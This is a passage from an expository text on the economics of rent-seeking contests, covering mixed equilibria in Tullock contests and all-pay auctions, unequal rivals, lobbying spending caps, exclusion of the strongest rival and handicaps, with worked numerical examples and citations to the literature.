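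A rival's reach is the highest score it could choose without making a loss if it were certain to win. With m prizes, the threshold is the (m + 1)th highest reach. A rival's power is its payoff from winning with a score equal to the threshold. In equilibrium, each rival's expected payoff is its power, or zero if its power is negative. In the basic auction with one prize, a rival's reach is its value, so the threshold is v2 and the expected payoffs are v1 − v2 and zero, as derived above.

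Siegel illustrates the result with three firms lobbying for a monopoly. Suppose the monopoly is worth 100 to each firm, and that to reach the threshold firm 1 would have to spend 60, firm 2 the full 100, and firm 3 more than 100. Firm 1's expected payoff is then 40, the others' payoffs are zero, and total spending is 60 on average. Firm 3's reputation lets it buy modest amounts of influence cheaply. If those amounts are cheap enough, though not free, firm 3 takes part and sometimes wins. In the basic auction, the weakest rival stays out because it is at a disadvantage at every level of spending. Few real lobbyists are at such a disadvantage, so the prediction that only two rivals will compete depends heavily on the simple cost assumption.

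Expected payoffs do not depend on how much a rival pays when it loses, as long as it pays something. So if a court returned half of the loser's outlay, two equal claimants would bid more, and their expected payoffs would still be zero.

Siegel's formula requires that exactly one rival has zero power and that this rival's costs are still rising as it approaches the threshold. With values of 100, 50 and 50, two rivals have zero power. The payoffs still follow the formula in this case, but they need not in general. Siegel constructs a contest in which two rivals have zero power and a third, whose power can be arbitrarily low, wins almost every time. That equilibrium disappears if the prize's value to one of the zero-power rivals changes slightly.

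### What can it mean to draw a budget at random?

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, call it naive to interpret a mixed strategy literally, as a general or litigant choosing a budget at random. People do randomise, they note, but usually to influence someone else. A tax authority audits at random so that taxpayers know they might be audited, and it cares about the probability of an audit. A claimant facing a uniformly random opponent has no such motive. Every outlay from 0 to 100 gives the claimant an expected payoff of zero, so it has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that keep its opponent indifferent.

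The risk of being found out could give a claimant a reason to randomize. If it has decided to spend 40 and its opponent finds out, the opponent can win by spending 40.01. An opponent who finds out only that the claimant will draw a number between 0 and 100 has learned nothing useful. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* models two-person games in which each player thinks there is some chance that the other will discover its strategy. Almost every type of player then strictly prefers the strategy it chooses, and behaviour in the model can come close to the original mixed equilibrium. This explanation suits a military planner who worries about spies better than a litigant who must file costs in public.

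Nobody has to randomise if the game describes many conflicts instead of one. Osborne imagines a large population for each role, in which each individual always makes the same choice but choices differ between individuals. If litigants' habitual budgets are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the courts pair them at random, each litigant faces the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium. The model then predicts average spending across all the cases, which court records could test. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this account needs some process that leads the population to these frequencies and keeps it there. Simply responding to the rival's last outlay would not do this, because it produces the endless cycle of raising and dropping out.

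The randomness may also come from circumstances the model leaves out, such as small private differences between rivals. Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that people base deliberate decisions on factors they consider irrelevant. If a manager's choices depended on what the manager ate for breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium.

The remaining interpretation treats the probabilities as beliefs. Each general chooses one budget for their own reasons, and the distribution describes what the other side expects them to spend. This makes sense for a war that happens only once, but the model then predicts much less. Given those beliefs, any budget from 0 to V is a best reply, so two equal sides that spent almost nothing would fit the theory as well as two that spent almost 2V between them.

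## What happens as a Tullock contest becomes more decisive?

Two equal claimants to land worth 100 spend more as r rises, until at r = 2 they spend the full 100 between them. Above that, a higher r changes how each claimant varies its spending, but each still spends 50 on average.

Up to r = 2, each claimant spends rV/4. With V = 100, that is 12.5 at r = 0.5, 25 at r = 1 and 50 at r = 2. Each still wins half of the time, so the extra spending only lowers their expected payoff, from 37.5 to 25 and then to zero. Above r = 2, no pure equilibrium exists, so the claimants have to randomise.

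### Spending in whole units

Tullock published his contest in 1980, but economists had only conjectures about whether it had an equilibrium for r above 2. In 1991 Rowley listed the question among three important theoretical problems in rent-seeking research. Most economists who studied high values of r changed the game, for instance by letting the rivals take turns to bid. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, kept the original game but began by allowing only whole units of spending. Each rival then has a finite number of choices, so by Nash's theorem the game has an equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies. Because the two rivals are interchangeable, the game has an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy.

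The same indifference condition as in the all-pay auction determines the probabilities. Suppose r = 3 and the prize is worth three units. Each rival then spends nothing with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7 and two units with probability 3/7. A rival that spends one unit wins every time against an opponent that spends nothing, half the time against one that also spends one unit, and one time in nine against one that spends two. Its overall chance of winning is 17/42, and its expected payoff is 3/14 of a unit. Spending nothing or two units gives the same expected payoff. On average, the rivals together spend 86% of the prize's value.

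If the prize is worth four units, the contest has more than one equilibrium. Baye and colleagues give two, and in both each rival spends either nothing or two units. The probability of spending nothing is 5/14 in the first, which gives a dissipation rate of 64%, and 3/38 in the second, which gives 92%. Any probability between these also gives an equilibrium. If claimants could hire lawyers only in blocks that cost a quarter of the land's value, the model would therefore allow a wide range of average spending.

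Smaller spending units remove most of this uncertainty. For a prize worth Q units, with Q above 2, the dissipation rate in a symmetric equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/Q for every finite r above 2. This minimum is 50% when the prize is worth four units and 97.5% when it is worth 80. If the prize is $100 and the rivals can spend any whole number of cents, the minimum is 99.98%.

Baye and colleagues then let the unit of spending shrink to zero. In the limit, an existence theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin applies. The chance of winning jumps only where both rivals spend nothing, and either rival gains from the jump by spending a little. The contest therefore has a symmetric mixed equilibrium with full dissipation for every r above 2. Baye and colleagues left the form of the equilibrium strategies to future research.

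### Why the rivals use isolated amounts

In the all-pay auction, each equal rival chooses its spending at random, with all amounts between 0 and V equally likely. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, proved that a noisy contest with r above 2 has a different kind of equilibrium. In a symmetric equilibrium, the rivals choose only from an infinite list of separate amounts, each with positive probability.

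The proof looks at rival 1's expected payoff as its own spending x varies. Against an opponent that spends a fixed amount y, the payoff is the smooth curve

V × x^r / (x^r + y^r) − x

and against a mixed strategy it is an average of such curves. Ewerhart shows that this average is analytic for positive x, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point. If an analytic function takes the same value at infinitely many points that crowd towards some positive x, it must have that value everywhere. Rival 1's payoff is not constant, since it is negative when x is above V. But all the amounts that rival 1 uses must have the same payoff, which is also the highest it can get. These amounts must therefore be isolated peaks of the payoff curve, and they can crowd together only at zero.

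The argument fails for the all-pay auction because the chance of winning jumps when x passes y. Averaged over the rival's possible outlays y, the chance of winning can rise in a straight line with x, so every outlay from 0 to V can have the same payoff.

The list of amounts must also be infinite. Neither rival spends exactly zero with positive probability, for the same reason as in the auction. Suppose there were a lowest positive amount y. A rival that spends y never has more than an even chance of winning, so 1 − p is at least one-half against every outlay its opponent might choose. The first-order condition, averaged over those outlays, is

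y = r × (average of p(1 − p)) × V

The right-hand side is at least r/2 times the rival's expected winnings. If r is above 2, the rival spends more than it expects to win and would do better to spend nothing. So the list has no lowest amount, and the amounts continue down towards zero. As they do, the chance of winning and the expected payoff also fall towards zero. Since every amount on the list has the same expected payoff, they all break even, and dissipation is complete.

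### The equilibrium at r = 3

Ewerhart calculated the amounts and probabilities numerically. The table gives his figures for r = 3, scaled to a prize of 100.

| Outlay | Probability | Contribution to average spending |
|---|---|---|
| 60.11 | 0.7938 | 47.7 |
| 14.35 | 0.1440 | 2.1 |
| 4.70 | 0.0394 | 0.2 |
| 1.82 | 0.0133 | 0.02 |
| 0.79 | 0.0052 | less than 0.01 |
| All smaller outlays | 0.0043 | less than 0.01 |

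The contributions add up to an average outlay of 50 per claimant, or 100 for the two together. Because every outlay breaks even, a claimant who spends 60.11 wins about 60% of the time, and one who spends 14.35 wins about 14% of the time. An outlay of 14.35 has almost no chance against 60.11, but it wins half of the time against an equal outlay and 97% of the time against 4.70.

An outlay between these amounts loses money on average. A claimant who spends 35 wins about 94% of the time against an opponent who spends 14.35, but only 16% of the time against one who spends 60.11. Opponents who spend 14.35 are too rare to justify the outlay, so the claimant loses about 2.2 on average. Ewerhart calls this the cost of being "halfhearted". Neither the lottery contest nor the all-pay auction has such a cost. The lottery contest between equals has a single best outlay, and expected payoffs fall steadily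 on either side of it. In the auction, every outlay up to V gives the same expected payoff.

A rough calculation, which Ewerhart uses to start his numerical work, explains most of the pattern. Suppose an outlay on the list always beats lower ones and loses to higher ones, so that only ties are uncertain. The break-even and first-order conditions then give a highest outlay of V × r/(r + 2), which each rival uses with probability 4/(r + 2). Each further outlay is (r − 2)/(r + 2) times the one above it, and the probabilities shrink by the same factor. With V = 100 and r = 3, the highest outlay is 60, with probability 0.8, and the next is 12, with probability 0.16.

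The formula also shows how the pure equilibrium breaks down. At r = 2, each claimant always spends 50. At r = 2.1, each spends about 51 in 98% of plays and very little in the rest. Those rare low outlays raise the opponent's chance of winning just enough to make spending 51 worthwhile. As r rises further, claimants drop below their highest outlay more often but by less. By r = 10, each possible outlay is roughly two-thirds of the next higher one, and the outlays start to resemble the even spread of the all-pay auction.

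### How often the rivals spend more than the prize

Average total spending is 100 whenever r is at least 2, but how often overdissipation occurs varies with r. The last column of the next table follows from Ewerhart's numerical distributions.

| r | Highest outlay (probability) | Second-highest outlay (probability) | Chance that total spending exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 55.6 (89%) | 7.2 (9%) | 79% |
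| 3 | 60.1 (79%) | 14.4 (14%) | 63% |
| 4 | 67.0 (65%) | 26.7 (19%) | 42% |
| 5 | 71.9 (55%) | 36.2 (20%) | 52% |
| 10 | 83.9 (31%) | 61.8 (16%) | 47% |
| All-pay auction | none | none | 50% |

The chance that total spending exceeds 100 does not fall steadily, because the claimants choose from a set of discrete amounts. At r = 4, the highest and second-highest amounts add up to 94, so the total exceeds 100 only if both claimants choose the highest. At r = 5, those two amounts add up to 108, so the total also exceeds 100 if one claimant chooses the highest and the other the second-highest.

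Just above r = 2, overdissipation is almost certain but very small, because both claimants nearly always spend slightly more than 50. Even at r = 3, total spending never exceeds 120.2. The all-pay auction produces overdissipation less often than a contest just above r = 2, but total spending in the auction can approach 200.

### Equal payoffs without equal strategies

In *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, Alcalde and Dahm (2010) prove that every contest in a certain class has a mixed equilibrium with the same payoffs as the all-pay auction. The class is defined mainly by the elasticity of a rival's chance of winning, meaning the percentage by which this chance rises when the rival spends 1% more. It includes the Tullock contest when r is at least 2. The result allows for more than two rivals and for different valuations of the prize.

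The limit of 2 is easiest to explain with two rivals. The elasticity of the Tullock function is r(1 − p). A rival that spends less than its opponent has a p below one-half, so at r = 2 or more its elasticity is above 1, and its winnings grow faster than its spending until it catches up. If spending half as much as the opponent would make a profit, matching the opponent would make a larger one. A rival that knows its opponent's outlay should therefore either outspend it or stay out, much as in the auction, though here it should outspend the opponent by more than a cent. Ewerhart calls contests with this property elastic and proves that in any equilibrium of an elastic contest, at most one rival has a positive expected payoff.

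Alcalde and Dahm found one equilibrium with the auction's payoffs but left open whether the contest had others with different payoffs. Ewerhart (2017), in *Contests with small noise and the robustness of the all-pay auction*, introduced a measure of how close a contest is to the auction and gave conditions under which every equilibrium has the auction's payoffs and expected total spending. In a Tullock contest between two rivals, these conditions hold whenever r is above 2.

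Ewerhart (2024), in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest*, proved that the two-player contest has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies, which ruled out the remaining possibility that strategies differ between equilibria. The multiple equilibria that Baye and colleagues found for a prize of four units therefore result from the coarse units and disappear when rivals can spend any amount.

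### Two unequal rivals

*Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) describes three ranges of r when one claimant values the land more than the other. The equilibrium is pure up to the existence limit, where r = 1 + (v2/v1)^r. Between that limit and r = 2, only the weaker claimant randomises. Above 2, both randomise, and their average spending, chances of winning and payoffs are the same as in the all-pay auction.

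*The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang 2010) constructs equilibria for all three ranges. In the middle range, the weaker claimant can neither always take part nor always stay out. The stronger claimant therefore spends a fixed amount, at which the weaker one would just break even if it took part and spent optimally. The weaker claimant takes part just often enough to make that fixed amount the stronger one's best choice.

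The weaker claimant breaks even only if it wins with probability 1 − 1/r, so it spends v2(1 − 1/r) when it takes part. By the Tullock function, the stronger claimant then spends this amount divided by (r − 1)^(1/r). From the stronger claimant's first-order condition, the weaker one takes part with probability v2/v1 divided by (r − 1)^(1/r). The table applies these formulas to v1 = 100 and v2 = 50, for which the range of r with a pure-strategy equilibrium ends at about 1.38.

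| r | Stronger claimant's average spending | Weaker claimant's average spending | How often the weaker one takes part | Stronger claimant's chance of winning | Payoffs (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 11.1 | always | 67% | 44.4, 5.6 |
| 1.38 | 27.7 | 13.9 | always | 72% | 44.6, 0 |
| 1.5 | 26.5 | 13.2 | 79% | 74% | 47.1, 0 |
| 2 or more | 25 | 12.5 | 50% | 75% | 50, 0 |

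At r = 1.5, the weaker claimant spends 16.7 in 79% of plays and nothing in the rest. Because the weaker claimant sometimes spends nothing, the stronger one can spend less and win more often. Both claimants' average spending falls through the middle range, even though the contest is becoming more decisive. The weaker claimant's payoff has already reached zero at r = 1.38, so beyond that point only the stronger claimant gains as r rises, and its gains stop at r = 2.

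At r = 2, the stronger claimant spends 25 every time. In the all-pay auction, it draws a number between 0 and 50, which also averages 25. Between these two cases, Ewerhart notes that the stronger claimant uses the same mixed strategy as two equal rivals who value the prize at v2. The weaker one stays out with probability 1 − v2/v1 and otherwise uses that strategy too. At r = 3, the stronger claimant therefore spends about 30 in 79% of plays and about 7 in another 14%. The weaker one stays out half of the time and otherwise spends these amounts with the same probabilities.

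The equilibrium is unique in all three ranges. Ewerhart's 2017 work on biased contests covered r up to 2. Feng and Lu studied the intermediate range separately that year in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in two-player asymmetric Tullock contests with intermediate discriminatory power*. The uniqueness theorem of 2024 covers the remaining range, r above 2.

### A contest with two kinds of judge

Raising r moves a lottery contest towards an all-pay auction, and so can mixing the two rules, as Amegashie (2012) does in *A nested contest*. With probability λ, a strict judge gives the prize to whoever spent most. Otherwise, a second judge decides by the lottery rule. The rivals must choose their spending before they know which judge will decide. One of Amegashie's examples is figure skating, where the scoring system introduced after the 2002 Winter Olympics counted the marks of nine judges selected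 at random from twelve.

For equal rivals, any positive λ rules out a pure equilibrium, because a rival could win over the strict judge by adding a cent to an equal outlay. Unequal rivals have a pure equilibrium if λ is at most

(v1 − v2)² / (3v1² + 3v2² + 2v1v2)

which is about 5% for values of 100 and 50, and less than one-third however unequal the rivals are. The stronger rival already spends more under the lottery rule, so it wins the strict judge's vote at no extra cost. If λ is small, the weaker rival does not find it worthwhile to overtake. Both then compete only for the second judge's decision, and each spends 1 − λ times as much as in a lottery contest.

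A mixture of the lottery and all-pay rules can therefore produce less spending than either rule alone. With values of 100 and 50 and λ = 0.05, the claimants spend 31.7 in total, compared with 33.3 in the lottery contest and 37.5 in the all-pay auction.

Amegashie also states that the mixed contest has an equilibrium with the auction's payoffs whenever λ is at least 0.25. This cannot be right for λ below one-half. With two equal claimants and λ = 0.25, each would spend 50 on average in such an equilibrium and expect a payoff of zero. But a claimant who spent 10 against an opponent who always spent 50 would win the lottery judge's vote one time in six, and more often if the opponent's spending varied around that average. The lottery judge decides three-quarters of the cases, so spending 10 would return at least 12.5 on average. The proof mistakenly averages the elasticities of the two rules,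 which does not give the elasticity of the combined rule. Amegashie also claims that a pure equilibrium and one with the auction's payoffs can exist side by side, but this depends on the same step, so that claim fails too.

The mixed contest can look very decisive. At λ = 0.4, a claimant who spends 10% more than an equal opponent wins 71% of the time, almost the same as in a Tullock contest with r = 10. Yet only the Tullock contest has the same payoffs as the auction, because the two contests reward small outlays differently. An outlay of 5 against 50 is practically worthless at r = 10, but in the mixed contest it brings in about 5.5 on average through the lottery judge. As long as small outlays make a profit, competition cannot push payoffs down to zero.

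### When the auction can stand in for a noisy contest

For two rivals in a Tullock contest with r of at least 2, the all-pay auction's formulas give average spending, chances of winning and payoffs exactly. An economist estimating the expected cost of a lawsuit therefore needs to establish only that r is at least 2, not its precise value. This condition is not very demanding, since at r = 2 a side that spends 10% more than its rival wins only 55% of the time.

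When r is below 2, the all-pay auction's error in estimating total spending depends on how close the rivals' values are. At r = 1.5, two claimants who both value the land at 100 spend 75 in total, so the auction's figure of 100 is a third too high. If the values are 100 and 50, they spend 39.7, and the auction's figure of 37.5 is slightly too low.

The auction is a poorer guide to what happens in a single conflict. If r = 3, most budgets in disputes between equals will be close to 60% of the prize, with a smaller group near 14%. A researcher who expected the auction's even spread of budgets between zero and the full prize might conclude that the litigants were not playing an equilibrium. A court relying on the auction would also expect the two sides together to occasionally spend nearly twice the prize, which never happens in the equilibrium at r = 3.

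A third rival makes the comparison less exact. With n equal rivals, Ewerhart's symmetric mixed equilibria exist once r exceeds n/(n − 1), which is 1.5 for three rivals. At r = 1.6, all three claimants to the land may randomise and spend 100 in total on average, as in the auction. But in another equilibrium, which is pure, one claimant stays out and the other two spend 80 between them.

The auction's main practical advantage is that it is easy to solve. Ewerhart (2026), in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest*, proves that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots gives the equilibrium spending, chances of winning or payoffs for n unequal rivals. In the basic auction, a single subtraction gives the payoffs. It is this easy only when the rivals know each other's values. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, shows that this assumption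 is also crucial to one of the auction's best-known predictions, that total spending falls as one rival becomes stronger.

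## Which model predicts more spending when rivals are unequal?

When one claimant values the land at 100 and the other at 50, their total spending is higher in an all-pay auction than in a lottery contest, 37.5 against 33.3. If the weaker claimant values the land at only 25, the two spend more in the lottery contest, 20 against 15.6. The table applies the equilibrium formulas derived above.

| | Lottery contest (100, 50) | All-pay auction (100, 50) | Lottery contest (100, 25) | All-pay auction (100, 25) |
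|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger claimant's average spending | 22.2 | 25 | 16 | 12.5 |
| Weaker claimant's average spending | 11.1 | 12.5 | 4 | 3.1 |
| Total spending | 33.3 | 37.5 | 20 | 15.6 |
| Stronger claimant's chance of winning | 67% | 75% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Stronger claimant's payoff | 44.4 | 50 | 64 | 75 |
| Weaker claimant's payoff | 5.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both examples, the stronger claimant does better under the auction and the weaker claimant does worse. Which rule leads to more spending depends on how unequal the claimants are.

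### Where the ranking changes

Total spending is v1v2/(v1 + v2) in the lottery contest and v2(v1 + v2)/(2v1) in the auction. The lottery total is larger when

2v1² > (v1 + v2)²

which means that v2/v1 is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With values of 100 and 41.4, both totals are 29.3. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Contest effort*, trace this condition to a more general one that Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, obtained for any number of rivals.

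The condition can also be written in terms of p1, the stronger claimant's chance of winning the lottery contest. Total spending is p1 × v2 in the lottery contest and v2/(2p1) in the auction, so the lottery contest produces more spending when p1 exceeds 1/√2, or about 71%. Above the same threshold, the stronger claimant prefers the lottery contest to a free coin toss for the prize.

Suppose the weaker claimant's value stays at 50 while the stronger one's rises from 50 to 100 and then to 200. Total spending in the lottery contest rises from 25 to 33.3 and then to 40. In the auction, it falls from 50 to 37.5 and then to 31.3.

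As the stronger claimant's value rises, the weaker one stays out of the auction more often, which economists call discouragement. The stronger one still spends only 25 on average, so total spending falls. In the lottery contest, extra spending always slightly improves a claimant's chance of winning, and the stronger claimant raises its spending by more than the weaker one cuts back. If the stronger claimant's value kept rising, total spending would approach 50 in the lottery and 25 in the auction.

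At the switch point, Mealem and Nitzan expect a politician who collects the spending to choose the lottery contest, because its revenue is certain and the auction's is random. But they assume the politician is risk-neutral, and a risk-neutral politician would be indifferent, so their argument works only for a politician who dislikes risk.

A third rival can change the ranking too. With values of 100 and 50, total spending is 37.5 in the auction and 33.3 in the lottery contest. A third rival who values the prize at 45 would stay out of the auction but enter the lottery contest, raising its total to 38.3. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2012), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests*, describe this as a trade-off between competitive pressure and entry, since the lottery contest draws in more rivals than the auction but puts less pressure on them.

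Adding rivals makes less difference when the two strongest value the prize similarly. If they value it at 100 and 90, their total spending in the auction is 85.5. Total spending in the lottery contest exceeds that only if at least 18 rivals who value the prize at 90 compete against the one who values it at 100.

### Excluding the strongest rival

Some organisers want the rivals to spend as much as possible, such as a politician who receives the spending as campaign contributions. In 1993 Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed that such a politician may gain by barring the lobbyist who values the prize most, a result known as the exclusion principle.

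Suppose three lobbyists value a licence at 100, 40 and 39. In the all-pay auction, the third stays out and the other two spend a combined 28 on average. If the politician bars the strongest, the remaining two are almost equal and spend a combined 38.5 on average. Barring the strongest raises total spending here as long as the third lobbyist values the licence at more than about 31. Below that, the remaining contest is too uneven, or the stakes are too low, to make up for losing the strongest lobbyist.

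Fang shows that the principle does not apply to the lottery contest. In the same example, all three lobbyists take part and spend 33 in total, and the strongest spends about 22 of that. If the politician bars the strongest, the other two each raise their spending from between 5 and 6 to about 10, but the total falls to 19.7.

The share functions introduced earlier explain why this always happens. Removing an active rival removes its share, so the other shares must grow until they add up to 1 again, and they grow only if total spending falls.

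A politician who bars the strongest lobbyist from the auction gains 10.5 in contributions, but that lobbyist loses an expected payoff of 60. The licence then goes to someone who values it at about 40, whereas the strongest lobbyist would otherwise win it 80% of the time. The principle also assumes that the politician must give the licence to the highest spender among those who remain. The politician can do much better without that restriction, as the results on handicaps below show.

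### Limiting what each rival may spend

Che and Gale showed in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998) that a legal limit on contributions can increase them if the contest is an all-pay auction.

Two lobbyists value a licence at 100 and 40. Without a spending limit, they spend a total of 28 on average, and the stronger one wins 80% of the time. A limit of 18 each raises the total to 36. If one lobbyist spends 18, the other can match it for an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 to the stronger lobbyist and 20 to the weaker one. Both amounts exceed 18, and spending less would lose for certain, so both spend exactly 18.

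The stronger lobbyist can no longer win by outspending its rival, so the weaker one has no reason to stay out. The weaker lobbyist's average spending rises from 8 to 18, while the stronger one's falls only from 20 to 18.

With two unequal rivals, a spending limit raises total spending only if it is between v2(v1 + v2)/(4v1) and v2/2. With values of 100 and 40, that range runs from 14 to 20. A limit below 14 reduces total spending, as legislators would expect. A limit between 20 and 40 leaves the average total at 28, although it changes how the lobbyists randomise. At a limit of 30, for example, the stronger lobbyist spends 30 half of the time and otherwise draws an amount between 0 and 20. The range that raises spending is narrower when rivals are more alike. With values of 100 and 80, it runs from 36 to 40.

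With more lobbyists, even a low limit can raise total spending. If a third lobbyist values the licence at 39 and the limit is 12.5, all three find it worthwhile to spend the maximum, since a one-third chance of winning is worth at least 13 to each. They spend 37.5 in total, compared with 28 from two active lobbyists without a limit.

In the lottery contest, Fang finds no such effect. Without a limit, lobbyists with values of 100 and 40 spend 20.4 and 8.2. A limit of 18 forces the stronger one to cut back, and the weaker one raises its spending to 8.8 in response, so the total falls from 28.6 to 26.8. The weaker lobbyist was already competing before the limit, so the limit raises its spending only slightly.

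Che and Gale point out that real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after the law restricted contributions. They do not treat this as proof, because other things changed during those years and donors could get around the limits by giving to political parties. The doubling is also weak evidence for the auction over the lottery contest, since spending rises in both when winning becomes more valuable.

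A legislature also has to set a limit before it knows who will compete for each favour. In *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying*, Matějka, Onderstal and De Waegenaere (2002) find that a lower limit can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the spending expected before the rivals' values are known. The limit of 18 raises the total by 8 if the values are 100 and 40, but lowers it from 100 to 36 if both are 100.

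### When rivals can exceed the limit at a cost

In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a 2006 comment on Che and Gale's article, Kaplan and Wettstein argue that most limits only make extra spending more expensive. Their example is Israel's 1999 election, after which the winning candidate's party received a fine of $3.2 million for breaking campaign finance law. If they are right, the stronger lobbyist can still outspend the weaker one under a cap, and the increase in total spending that Che and Gale predicted disappears.

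Suppose each unit contributed above a limit of 18 incurs a fine of 1, so that it costs 2. Both lobbyists face the same schedule, so whoever spends more in total also contributes more. The contest is therefore the original auction, with the lobbyists choosing total costs instead of contributions. With values of 100 and 40, together they still spend an average of 28, and the stronger one still wins 80% of the time. The politician receives only about 23.8 of that on average, and the other 4.2 goes on fines.

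Che and Gale replied the same year, again under the title *Caps on Political Lobbying*. They accepted that fines do not affect total cost, and showed that this holds even when one lobbyist raises money more cheaply than the other. They then gave two cases where a limit that lobbyists can exceed still raises total cost.

One involves penalties other than money, such as prison. Suppose both lobbyists value the licence at 100, but a unit of contributions costs one of them 1 to raise and the other 2. Without a limit on contributions, their costs total 50 on average. A limit of 30, with a fine of 1 for each unit above it, leaves that total unchanged, because the fine is also twice as costly for the weaker fundraiser to pay. If the penalty is instead a risk of prison that both consider as bad as losing 1 for each excess unit, it adds the same amount to both lobbyists' costs. This is a larger proportional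 increase for the better fundraiser, whose advantage shrinks. Total cost, including the risk of prison, rises to 56.7, while contributions rise only from 37.5 to 37.9.

In the other case, lobbyists can replace money with effort. A limit on money then mainly restricts the better fundraiser, who had relied more on money, and this again makes the contest more even.

In *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, Pastine and Pastine (2009) report that the US Federal Election Commission imposed penalties in 600 cases between 2003 and 2008, totaling about $18.6 million. Authorities handled almost all campaign finance violations without criminal prosecution, so prison is rarely a realistic threat. If Kaplan and Wettstein are right, American limits enforced this way would have no effect on lobbying costs or policy. Pastine and Pastine object that this assumes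 the politician does not care which lobbyist wins.

Suppose the politician prefers the weaker lobbyist's policy, so that the stronger one must contribute at least 10 more to win. The values are again 100 and 40. Without a limit, the weaker lobbyist would contribute at most 40, and the stronger one can be sure of winning for 50. With a limit of 18 and a fine of 1 per excess unit, the weaker lobbyist would contribute at most 29, at a cost of 40. The stronger one must now contribute 39 to be sure of winning, at a cost of 60. The stronger lobbyist faces a larger fine because it has to contribute more to win.

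In equilibrium, the limit raises the lobbyists' average total cost from 38 to about 46. Contributions fall from 38 to about 35, though Pastine and Pastine show that they can rise in other cases. The politician follows their own preference 23% of the time instead of 20%. So a limit can make lobbying more expensive and still reduce its influence on policy, which a legislature could miss if it judged the limit only by the amount spent.

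Pastine and Pastine (2009) find that introducing a limit that nobody can exceed can raise contributions if the politician mildly favours the lobbyist who values winning less. Once the limit is low enough to affect contributions, tightening it always reduces them.

### Handicapping the stronger rival

An organiser can also change how much each rival's spending counts. Public procurement rules that favour local firms do this, as do handicaps in sport. Franke and colleagues let the organiser multiply each rival's spending by a weight before comparing the results. They prove that the best weights for an all-pay auction yield total spending of

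(v1 + v2)/2

If the rivals value the prize at 100 and 50, the organiser can even out the contest by counting the weaker rival's spending double. The stronger rival would never spend more than 100 and the weaker one never more than 50, and both amounts now count as 100, so they compete as equals. Each picks its spending at random, with every amount equally likely, the stronger between 0 and 100 and the weaker between 0 and 50. They spend 50 and 25 on average, for a total of 75, which is twice as much as without the handicap.

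The proof that no other weights do better is short for two rivals. Let k be the lower of the rivals' weighted values divided by the higher, where a weighted value is a rival's value times its weight. The auction formulas then give average spending of k × v1/2 for one rival and k × v2/2 for the other, or k(v1 + v2)/2 in total. Since k cannot exceed 1, the total is highest when the weights make the rivals exactly equal. Without weights, k is v2/v1, which gives the usual formula. The proof for more rivals is longer because some weights create several equilibria with different totals.

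In the lottery contest, weights change the rivals' chances of winning, p1 and p2, but rival i still spends p1 × p2 × v_i. Total spending is p1 × p2 × (v1 + v2), which is largest when the chances are even and then equals (v1 + v2)/4. With values of 100 and 50, the best handicap yields total spending of 37.5, half as much as in the auction.

Adding rivals narrows this gap but never closes it. With the best weights, at least the three strongest rivals compete in the lottery contest. If rivals value the prize at 100, 40 and 39, their total spending is 40.6 with these weights and 33 without weights. In the auction, the best weights yield 70 from the two strongest rivals alone. Franke and colleagues prove that, with the best weights in each contest, spending is higher in the auction for any number of rivals and any set of values, a result they call revenue dominance.

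The result also removes the reason for excluding anyone, since barring the strongest lobbyist raised the auction total only to 38.5, far below 70. Franke and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why research contests often attract only two serious competitors out of a large field, because an organiser who wants the most effort would design the contest that way even without colluding with them.

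The figure of (v1 + v2)/2 is a maximum only for weights that multiply spending. In *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, Gale and Stegeman (1994) instead give the weaker rival a fixed head start. Suppose the rivals' values are 100 and 40, and the stronger rival wins only if it outspends the weaker one by a margin set just below 60, so that it still gains from taking part. It then spends almost 60 more than it would have in the ordinary auction, and both rivals' chances of winning stay the same. Total spending rises from 28 to almost 88, compared with 70 under the best weights. Under this rule, an organiser never gains by excluding the strongest rival, though it may gain by excluding some of the others.

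An organiser who knows how much each rival values the prize could even sell it to the strongest rival for almost 100. Gale and Stegeman note that such a sale would look like a bribe, and that a contest helps a politician hide the sale.

### Choosing how decisive the contest is

The auction's revenue dominance holds when r is fixed at 1, as Franke and colleagues assume. In *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan find that a Tullock contest can always match or beat the auction if the organiser can choose r.

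In a pure equilibrium between two rivals, total spending is

r × p1 × p2 × (v1 + v2)

with or without weights. An organiser can raise it by increasing r or by making the rivals' chances more equal. Without a handicap, these two aims conflict. A higher r raises the favourite's chance of winning, and beyond the existence limit the weaker rival begins to stay out some of the time. With values of 100 and 50, total spending peaks at that limit, where r is about 1.38. The rivals then spend 41.6 in total, compared with 37.5 in the auction.

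Epstein and colleagues prove that whenever the two values differ, some r below 2 produces more total spending than the auction. The weaker rival breaks even both at the existence limit and in the auction, so its average spending is p2 × v2, where p2 is its chance of winning. The rivals' average spending is proportional to their values, so the total is p2 × (v1 + v2) in both cases. This total is higher at the existence limit because the weaker rival always has a better chance of winning there than in the auction, about 28% compared with 25% in this example.

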